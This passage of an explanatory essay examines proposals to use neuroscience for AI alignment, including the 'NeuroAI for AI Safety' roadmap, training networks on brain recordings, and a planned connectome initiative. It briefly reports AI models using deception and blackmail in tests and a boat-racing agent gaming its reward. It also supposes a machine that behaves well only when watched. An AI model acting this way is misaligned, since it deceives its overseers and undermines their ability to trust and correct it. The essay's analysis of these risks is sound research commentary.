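Marblestone has cited the success of such comparisons as a reason to describe the brain in AI's vocabulary. But the comparisons have distinguished poorly between loss functions. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" plots the scores of models submitted for comparison with nine sets of visual recordings, and the scores had stayed about level for six years. Another team compared language models with the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. A model trained to predict the next word did no better than one trained to translate German into English, although the listeners spoke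 only English. A network can therefore resemble the brain closely without sharing its goal. The comparisons may distinguish poorly because the networks are all too similar or because the recordings test the wrong things, and small changes in the scoring can reorder the models.

#### Working back from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for the reward that would explain it. The trouble is that many rewards explain the same behavior equally well. Suppose a rat in a maze can turn left or right, and chooses according to a common model of imperfect choice:

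P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_left − R_right)))

R_left and R_right are the rewards for the two turns, and β measures how consistently the rat picks the better one. If the rat turns left 88% of the time, β times the difference in reward is about 2. The difference could be 1 with a β of 2, or 4 with a β of 0.5. A consistent rat with a mild preference behaves just like an inconsistent rat with a strong one, and observing more turns can't distinguish them. Adding the same amount to both rewards also leaves the rat's choices unchanged. The rat might also be mistaken about which side has the food.

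This matters partly because rewards that fit the same past behavior can lead to different behavior in future. One person returns a lost wallet because they care about the owner, and another because they are afraid of being caught keeping it. A machine with the second person's reward would keep the wallet once it was sure that nobody was watching.

Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could narrow the possibilities. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error δ is

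δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward, V is the total future reward the animal expects, and γ is a number that discounts what comes later. Some dopamine neurons seem to signal δ. If an animal expected 0.6, nothing more was coming, and the neurons signaled an error of 0.2, the reward must have been 0.8. But this works only if researchers also know what the animal expected, which they would have to measure or model separately. The authors add that dopamine neurons carry varied signals, and that these depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. They report that studies of this kind have generally inferred the reward from behavior alone and looked at brain activity only afterwards.

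Comparing species could also help, since a drive that many mammals share is probably old and inborn. Researchers could match differences in behavior between species to differences in their genes and brain anatomy. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" cites a proposal to divide human values into what we share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what comes from society and culture. It covers species comparison in less detail than the other two methods and lists no cases where the method has recovered a reward function.

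"NeuroAI for AI Safety" is cautious overall. Human rewards are numerous, depend on context and bodily state, and change over a lifetime. Inverse reinforcement learning works only for small problems and relies on assumptions that probably don't hold. Data on inborn rewards are scarce outside songbirds, fruit flies and some rodent behavior. The roadmap also summarizes Byrnes's theory and calls it a "valuable synthesis", but doesn't evaluate it separately because it overlaps with other proposals. Marblestone's enthusiasm for the theory is therefore not a conclusion of the roadmap.

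### Training AI on brain recordings

It may be possible to train AI on brain activity without first working out the brain's goals. Marblestone gave Patel the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. Each picture comes with a one-word label, which conveys very little. If the network also had to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the picture, it might learn to represent cats and dogs more as people do, and so generalize better. Marblestone said he thought he had first seen the idea in a blog post by the writer Gwern.

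In symbols, the network would reduce a combined loss:

L = L_task + λ L_brain

L_task is the error in predicting the labels, L_brain is the error in predicting brain activity, and λ sets how much the brain data count. Suppose nearly all the cats in the training pictures are indoors and nearly all the dogs are outdoors. One network learns to recognize the animals and another the backgrounds, and both have a task loss of 0.1. If their brain losses are 0.3 and 0.8, and λ is 0.5, their combined losses are 0.25 and 0.5. Training now favors the network that recognizes animals, whereas the task loss alone favored neither. If λ were too large, the network would start learning the noise in the brain recordings.

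Marblestone compared this with his picture of the brain, in which the learning subsystem also has to predict the steering subsystem. He said the obstacle for engineers is collecting enough data, and that "if every iPhone was also a brain scanner", AI companies would already be training on brain signals.

#### Experiments on robustness

Several teams had tried versions of this before the roadmap. In one experiment, researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 grayscale pictures. They then trained an image classifier with an added penalty when the similarity between its responses to two pictures differed from the similarity between the mice's responses. When they added random noise to the test pictures, the classifier was 22.5% more accurate than one trained without the penalty. In another experiment, with 188 neurons from a higher visual area in macaques,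 the gain against deliberate tampering was as high as 20.9%, but about half that on pictures of a different kind.

These numbers look impressive partly because most such studies, as Mineault and colleagues point out, compare brain-trained networks with networks that have no defense. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which engineers tamper with the training pictures and teach the network to get them right anyway.

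"NeuroAI for AI Safety" makes the harder comparison in a simulation. A network that already resisted tampering stood in for the brain, and a second network learned from it. With the smallest training set, the second network was 45% accurate under attack if it learned only from labels, and 62% accurate if it also matched the first network's internal activity. Adversarial training reached 68%. Adding matching to adversarial training improved accuracy by at most 1%, a gain that engineers could also get by roughly doubling the computation. In a further test on small photographs, the benefit of matching shrank and then disappeared as the activity became noisier. This is a serious limitation because real brain recordings are noisy. The roadmap suggests training a model of the brain area first and using its cleaner predictions instead.

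By 2026 it was still unclear how much benefit to expect from brain data. Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, describes the improvements in earlier work as modest and derives an exchange rate between brain recordings and ordinary labeled examples. The rate depends on how closely the brain activity relates to the task, how noisy both kinds of data are, and how many recordings researchers already have. For example, if one recording were worth five labeled pictures, collecting it would make sense only if it cost less than the pictures. Pitkow also identifies conditions in which brain data could make a model substantially more robust to changes in its inputs. His analysis uses a simple linear model, so it can guide decisions about when to collect brain data but doesn't show that large networks will benefit.

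#### From perception to values

Resisting doctored photographs is very different from caring about people. In the roadmap's most relevant example, a team fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. But another team used scans of people listening to stories to improve speech models on tasks that depend on meaning. Mineault and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet clearly shown that brain data improves AI in a way that bears directly on safety.

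Brain recordings also compete with asking people or watching what they do. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" cites one study's estimate that many kinds of observable behavior convey at most about 10 bits of information a second, and another study's estimate that speech conveys about 39. Electrodes inside the brain had reached about 13 bits a second in decoding speech, and brain scanners about 7 in decoding text, at far greater cost. Recordings would therefore be most useful for things that people can't or won't report, such as an intuitive judgment or a hidden intention.

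The data are also growing slowly. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, by the authors' estimate, while computing power for AI doubles every six to ten months. At those rates, AI computing power grows at least 75-fold in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double. The number recorded with microscopes doubles every 1.6 years, which is still slower than AI computing power. For this reason, the authors want funders to pay for better recording tools, which they note would help neuroscience even if they did little for safety.

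### Other priorities in 2026

Researchers who want AI to learn from the brain don't all put safety first. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and program managers for a workshop on NeuroAI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reported on the workshop in January and included two analyses of the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. In April, a review with the same main title (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) turned the discussions into a research plan. Zador is the only author the review shares with the roadmap.

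Zador and colleagues organize their plan around three weaknesses of current AI: it struggles with the physical world, it mostly stops learning once training ends, and it needs too much energy and data. Their remedies include designing a robot's body and controller together, building systems that learn at several speeds, and using chips that compute only when something changes. The abstract lists ethics among the institutional conditions for the research, along with training and access to hardware, but safety is not one of the plan's three headings. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI systems can do.

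The two plans still overlap. Zador's evolutionary curriculum in the roadmap is meant to produce robots that handle unfamiliar objects well, which makes them both more capable and more robust. Zador and colleagues also give an example close to Marblestone's example of shame. They write that a presenter who is corrected in public feels embarrassed and avoids repeating the mistake, whereas a language model apologizes but cannot learn from any emotional consequence of its error. They treat artificial emotions mainly as an aid to learning and social interaction that machines lack, and in that discussion they don't say which emotions would make a machine safer.

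## Brain maps as a guide to aligning AI: the proposal and the objections

Marblestone does have a view on which inborn drives could make a machine safer. He would start with the ones that make people want to help each other, and he wants to look for them by mapping the brains of several mammals. The reasoning comes largely from Byrnes:

1. Language models will not reach general intelligence. AI researchers will end up with something more like a brain, which learns continually, builds a world model and uses it to plan for reward. This is a form of model-based reinforcement learning.
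2. Such a system needs a reward function, and its designers have to choose one.
3. The rewards that would make the system competent are far fewer than those that would give it human-like kindness.
4. Kindness will therefore not arrive along with competence. Designers will have to build it in, and the brain is their working example.

Marblestone is more confident in some of these claims than in others. The first premise is Byrnes's prediction, and Marblestone told Patel that he had no "super strong claim" that language models can't do it. He introduced the third premise with "if I channel Steve Byrnes more", and he was also giving Byrnes's view when he said that alignment is the main reason to study the steering subsystem. Speaking for himself, he said that it is probably possible to build very powerful systems of this kind without most human rewards, and that their goal might be to maximize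 paperclips.

Patel pressed him on the third premise, arguing that a machine that can learn physics and build spaceships must have some drive to explore, so competence requires at least some drives. Marblestone agreed and added an interest in other people, but he called the list "pretty minimal". A system that has already learned from text might need even less, since language models learned language without an infant's urge to make eye contact. Human sociopaths are some evidence for the premise, because they can be very capable with little concern for anyone else. But they still have most of the other human drives, so they don't show how short the list could be.

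Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he is growing more optimistic about alignment because mammals have a "maternal instinct", which lets a baby strongly control a far more intelligent and powerful mother. In Asterisk, Marblestone calls this idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research program, though still a speculative one. Researchers would look for the inborn circuits that respond to an infant, and for the learned circuits that extend the response to things like a doctor's letter about the child. They would also have to explain the limits of this care, because many mammal mothers ignore or attack the young of others, and an AI system with the same limits would care about very few people.

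### Five brains for $150 million

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. In August 2025, Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, asked the US Congress to pay for five of them. Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio, a Focused Research Organization that Convergent Research set up in 2021 to make brain mapping cheaper. Their Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would cost $150 million over five years, with $50 million for microscopes, robotics and storage and $100 million for staff, supplies and computing. They chose the animals for their contrasting social instincts:

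- **Laboratory mice**, one male and one female, are the mammals whose brains neuroscientists know best.
- **The prairie vole** forms lasting pairs, which mice do not.
- **The tree shrew** is closer to primates and highly territorial.
- **The naked mole-rat** lives in large cooperative colonies, and its brain may have found a different solution to the design of social rewards.

In the first year, the team would install its microscopes and release a trial image of 10 cubic millimeters of brain. By the end of the second, it would produce a complete map of the male mouse, labeled with cell types and the main neurotransmitters. In the third, it would label reward circuits and build an online viewer that AI companies could use. In the fourth, it would add the other three species and invite alignment researchers to a public hackathon to search for steering circuits. In the fifth, it would finish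 the data and open the facility to outside users. The timetable has no separate date for the female mouse.

Marblestone and Payne argue that studying several species would keep researchers from reading too much into one animal. But with one vole and two mice, it would be hard to tell which differences relate to pair bonding, because both species and individuals differ in many other ways. A meadow vole, a close relative of the prairie vole that doesn't usually form pairs, would make a sharper comparison. The plan also includes no human tissue, although Marblestone most wants to explain human kindness. He told Patel that a fuller program would add the human steering subsystem, and that the whole effort would cost between hundreds of millions and the low billions of dollars.

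The case for a Focused Research Organization is that nobody else has a reason to make the map. A company couldn't profit much from a map that everyone can use for free. A university laboratory can't put dozens of engineers on one five-year goal, because its students need theses and its staff need grants and tenure. Marblestone compares such projects to the Hubble Space Telescope, which helped every astronomer although it was not itself a discovery. He and Payne have a stake in this argument, since Convergent Research sets up such organizations and the new one would join E11 Bio among them.

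### Barcodes instead of proofreaders

The usual way to map a brain is to cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapted estimates from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for one mouse brain:

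| Step | Cost with electron microscopes | What E11 Bio expects to change |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | Light microscopes at a tenth of the cost |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons | $800 million | Software that is 10 to 100 times cheaper to run |
| Human proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion | Software does most of it with the help of barcodes |

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, starts with genetic instructions that make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. The researchers then soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which pulls the parts of the tissue far enough apart for a light microscope to resolve them. They stain some of the tags, take an image, wash the stain out and repeat with other tags. Electron microscopy doesn't allow this repetition because electron beams damage the tissue.

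With 18 tags, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. Suppose the software loses track of a thin fiber and finds 1,000 nearby fragments that might continue it. If all barcodes were equally common and the staining were perfect, the chance that at least one wrong fragment had the fiber's barcode would be about 0.4%. The software could therefore repair most breaks without human help. In practice, tags are less evenly distributed, and a missed stain changes the barcode.

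The first published test was on a piece of mouse hippocampus. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* reports that barcodes made automatic tracing of labeled neurons eight times more accurate, and that the software could reconnect fibers across breaks of hundreds of microns. This is good evidence that the central idea works. But the sample was about 10 million cubic microns, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and the published reconstruction shows only a sparse set of its neurons.

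Marblestone and Payne put the future cost of a mouse connectome at about $30 million, against a billion or more by older methods. Payne's earlier figures make this look optimistic. Even if imaging and tracing each became as much cheaper as he expects, together they would cost $38 million to $110 million, excluding proofreading. He forecast that the total cost would fall 100-fold within five years, which would bring the estimates in the table down to roughly $80 million to $220 million. He expected a cost of tens of millions only for later brains, after someone had paid for the development and the microscopes. The proposal's $150 million has to cover its microscopes and five brains.

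Patel asked whether waiting for cheaper technology would be wiser, since the first human genome cost about $3 billion and later ones cost hundreds of dollars. Marblestone largely agreed and said this was why E11 Bio had started with the method instead of trying to map a whole brain by brute force. He hopes for a similar fall in price but still expects data collection to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

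### Progress by late 2026

Payne predicted in December 2024 that a whole mouse connectome could be ready within five years if the imaged volume grew about tenfold each year. At that rate, going from the hippocampus sample to a whole mouse brain would take 4.7 years. E11 Bio's home page, *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, still displayed the same sample in July 2026. E11 Bio may have larger images that it hasn't released, but if the tenfold annual growth began only in July 2026, the imaged volume would reach a whole mouse brain in early 2031.

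The electron-microscope teams are far from a whole mouse brain as well. A Harvard team plans to image 10 cubic millimeters, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, between September 2023 and August 2028, according to *BRAIN CONNECTS*, a project description from the US National Institutes of Health. Marblestone and Payne would image the same volume in their first year and fifty times as much by the end of the second. Complete maps exist for much smaller animals. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, for instance, covers the whole brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, but by Payne's figure a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's.

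Marblestone told Patel in December 2025 that the funding was "very TBD". Philanthropists had funded E11 Bio so far, and he hoped that Tech Labs, a new National Science Foundation program, might help pay for mapping a mouse brain. He had approached AI companies seven or eight years earlier and found little interest. The field was still receiving money in 2026, but in smaller amounts than he wants. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes plans to extend the methods of Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, to more of biology. But Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, found the mood at a large neuroscience meeting that summer "febrile", partly because funding was "oscillating".

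### Seeing a network and understanding it

Even a perfect connectome would leave a lot out. It would show which neurons connect and, with PRISM, each cell's type and the molecules at its synapses. Marblestone told Patel that this is not the same as knowing how strong the connections are or what the circuit does when it runs. He would also record activity in some brains and train a model to predict that activity from the wiring. An adult brain would also be a poor place to look for training signals that operate only in infancy. This matters because Marblestone hypothesized in 2016 that cost functions change as an animal develops.

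Patel's more basic objection was that researchers can already see every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that he wants to know the brain's architecture, how it learns, what data it gets and what loss it reduces, rather than how it computes any particular thing it has learned, such as the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge. He cited a paper by Konrad Kording and Tim Lillicrap on what it means to understand a neural network. If people train a network to predict something complicated enough, they may never be able to describe everything it computes, but they can still describe those four things.

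But Patel pointed out that engineers know those things about a language model because they built it, not because they worked them out from the weights. Marblestone answered that a connectome would put a huge number of constraints on existing theories. It could show how many kinds of signal the steering subsystem sends, or whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing in the same way as to vision. Neuroscientists don't know even these basic facts, and he thinks one map would reveal them much faster than a long series of separate experiments.

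If Byrnes is right about the steering subsystem, this answer works better for that subsystem than for the cortex. Greg Wayne's point that structure is a poor guide to function applies to networks that people can train for many uses. An inborn circuit has a more fixed use, so its wiring should reveal more about its design. Even so, a map might show that a cell connects to a dopamine neuron without showing what makes the cell fire.

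Patel also pointed out that researchers are making progress by studying existing language models. Marblestone answered that nobody can do the same for a brain-like system that hasn't been built. That is true of the finished system, but smaller programs that use model-based reinforcement learning already play games and control robots. Researchers could give these programs candidate social rewards now, without a brain map, and see what the programs learn, though a map might suggest better candidates.

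### If language models are enough

Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that large language models might not need continual learning or an explicit world model. In that case, he writes, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". The case for brain maps therefore depends on the first premise.

Marblestone and Payne are less cautious in their proposal to Congress, where they offer the maps as a template for building social circuits into "frontier AI models", which currently means language models. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne argue that this training changes a model's outward behavior but seems to leave its internal drives untouched, so the model may resemble a sociopath who passes as cooperative. They cite tests in which models used deception and blackmail.

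Those tests are evidence of a problem, but they don't show that a mammal's social rewards would solve it. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment is hard partly because engineers add a reward to a network they have already trained, whereas evolution gave brains many drives that check one another. Engineers could try giving a language model several opposing rewards. But a thought assessor learns by predicting an inborn reaction, such as a flinch or a racing heart, and a language model has no such reactions, so someone would have to invent those as well.

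### Cruelty and sugar

Human social instincts produce cruelty as well as kindness. Marblestone replies that he doesn't want to copy the brain exactly, only to emulate the way it teaches itself. This is sensible, but if concern for friends and hostility to enemies share a circuit, as in Byrnes's sketch, an engineer can't learn from a wiring diagram what happens when half of the circuit is missing.

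Rewards can also fail when the world changes. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. People evolved to seek calories and social approval, and now have refined sugar and social media. Similarly, AI systems sometimes find a way to score well without doing what the designer intended. In one boat-racing game, an AI system learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups instead of finishing the race.

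The example of sugar weakens the hope that many competing drives will keep a system in balance. People have such drives, including ones that make them feel full, and many still overeat. A very capable AI system would also face situations much further removed from those mammals evolved for than a supermarket is. Marblestone accepts the general point, writing that a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not generalize to an artificial superintelligence, and that "we shouldn't oversell this" as a near-term path to alignment.

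### Ten years

The maps can help only if they are ready in time. Patel asked how far off advanced AI would have to be for this research to matter. Marblestone answered that it would not be very relevant if events followed *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. In that case, he said, a connectome might at most help tweak "certain things". His own timelines were "more in the 10-year-ish range", or about 2035 counting from December 2025.

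If the connectome initiative started in January 2027 and met every deadline, the first mouse map would be ready at the end of 2028 and the full set at the end of 2031. That would leave about four years to find the social circuits, confirm by experiment what they do, and turn them into a reward function that works in a machine. Marblestone writes that testing Byrnes's theory would require large mapping projects and new research groups, and then probably more than a few years.

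His ten-year estimate rested mostly on intuition. Language models seemed to him "weirdly different" from brains, and he was waiting for AI that looked more like one. He also said he had not really worked on AI since language models took off. Progress over the following year counted against this intuition. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that even AI experts had underestimated progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He reports that they had reached 94% by September.

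A mathematics benchmark doesn't measure whether a system can keep learning as a person does, and Todd (October 2026) also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. So the record doesn't show that the shortest timelines are right. But AI kept improving quickly without becoming much more like a brain, and Marblestone's ten-year estimate depended on the idea that the resemblance matters. It now seems more likely than it did in December 2025 that the maps will come too late to influence the first transformative systems.

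Faster AI could speed up the mapping too. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and interpreting the maps. It would help most with tracing and proofreading, which account for most of the cost. Preparing tissue and running microscopes would still take time.

### Software that can be proved secure

Marblestone is also interested in an approach to safety that doesn't depend on brain-like AI. Convergent Research set up a Focused Research Organization for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The same method can show that a program has no security holes of a certain kind, for example that nothing a user does in one part of memory can affect another part. Marblestone told Patel that AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would also be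 able to prove "insanely complex things" about software. He said that deciding what to prove would still be difficult. The engineers who run a power grid know what their code is for, but they may never have written down exactly what it must not do, and a correct proof of the wrong requirement would leave the grid open to attack.
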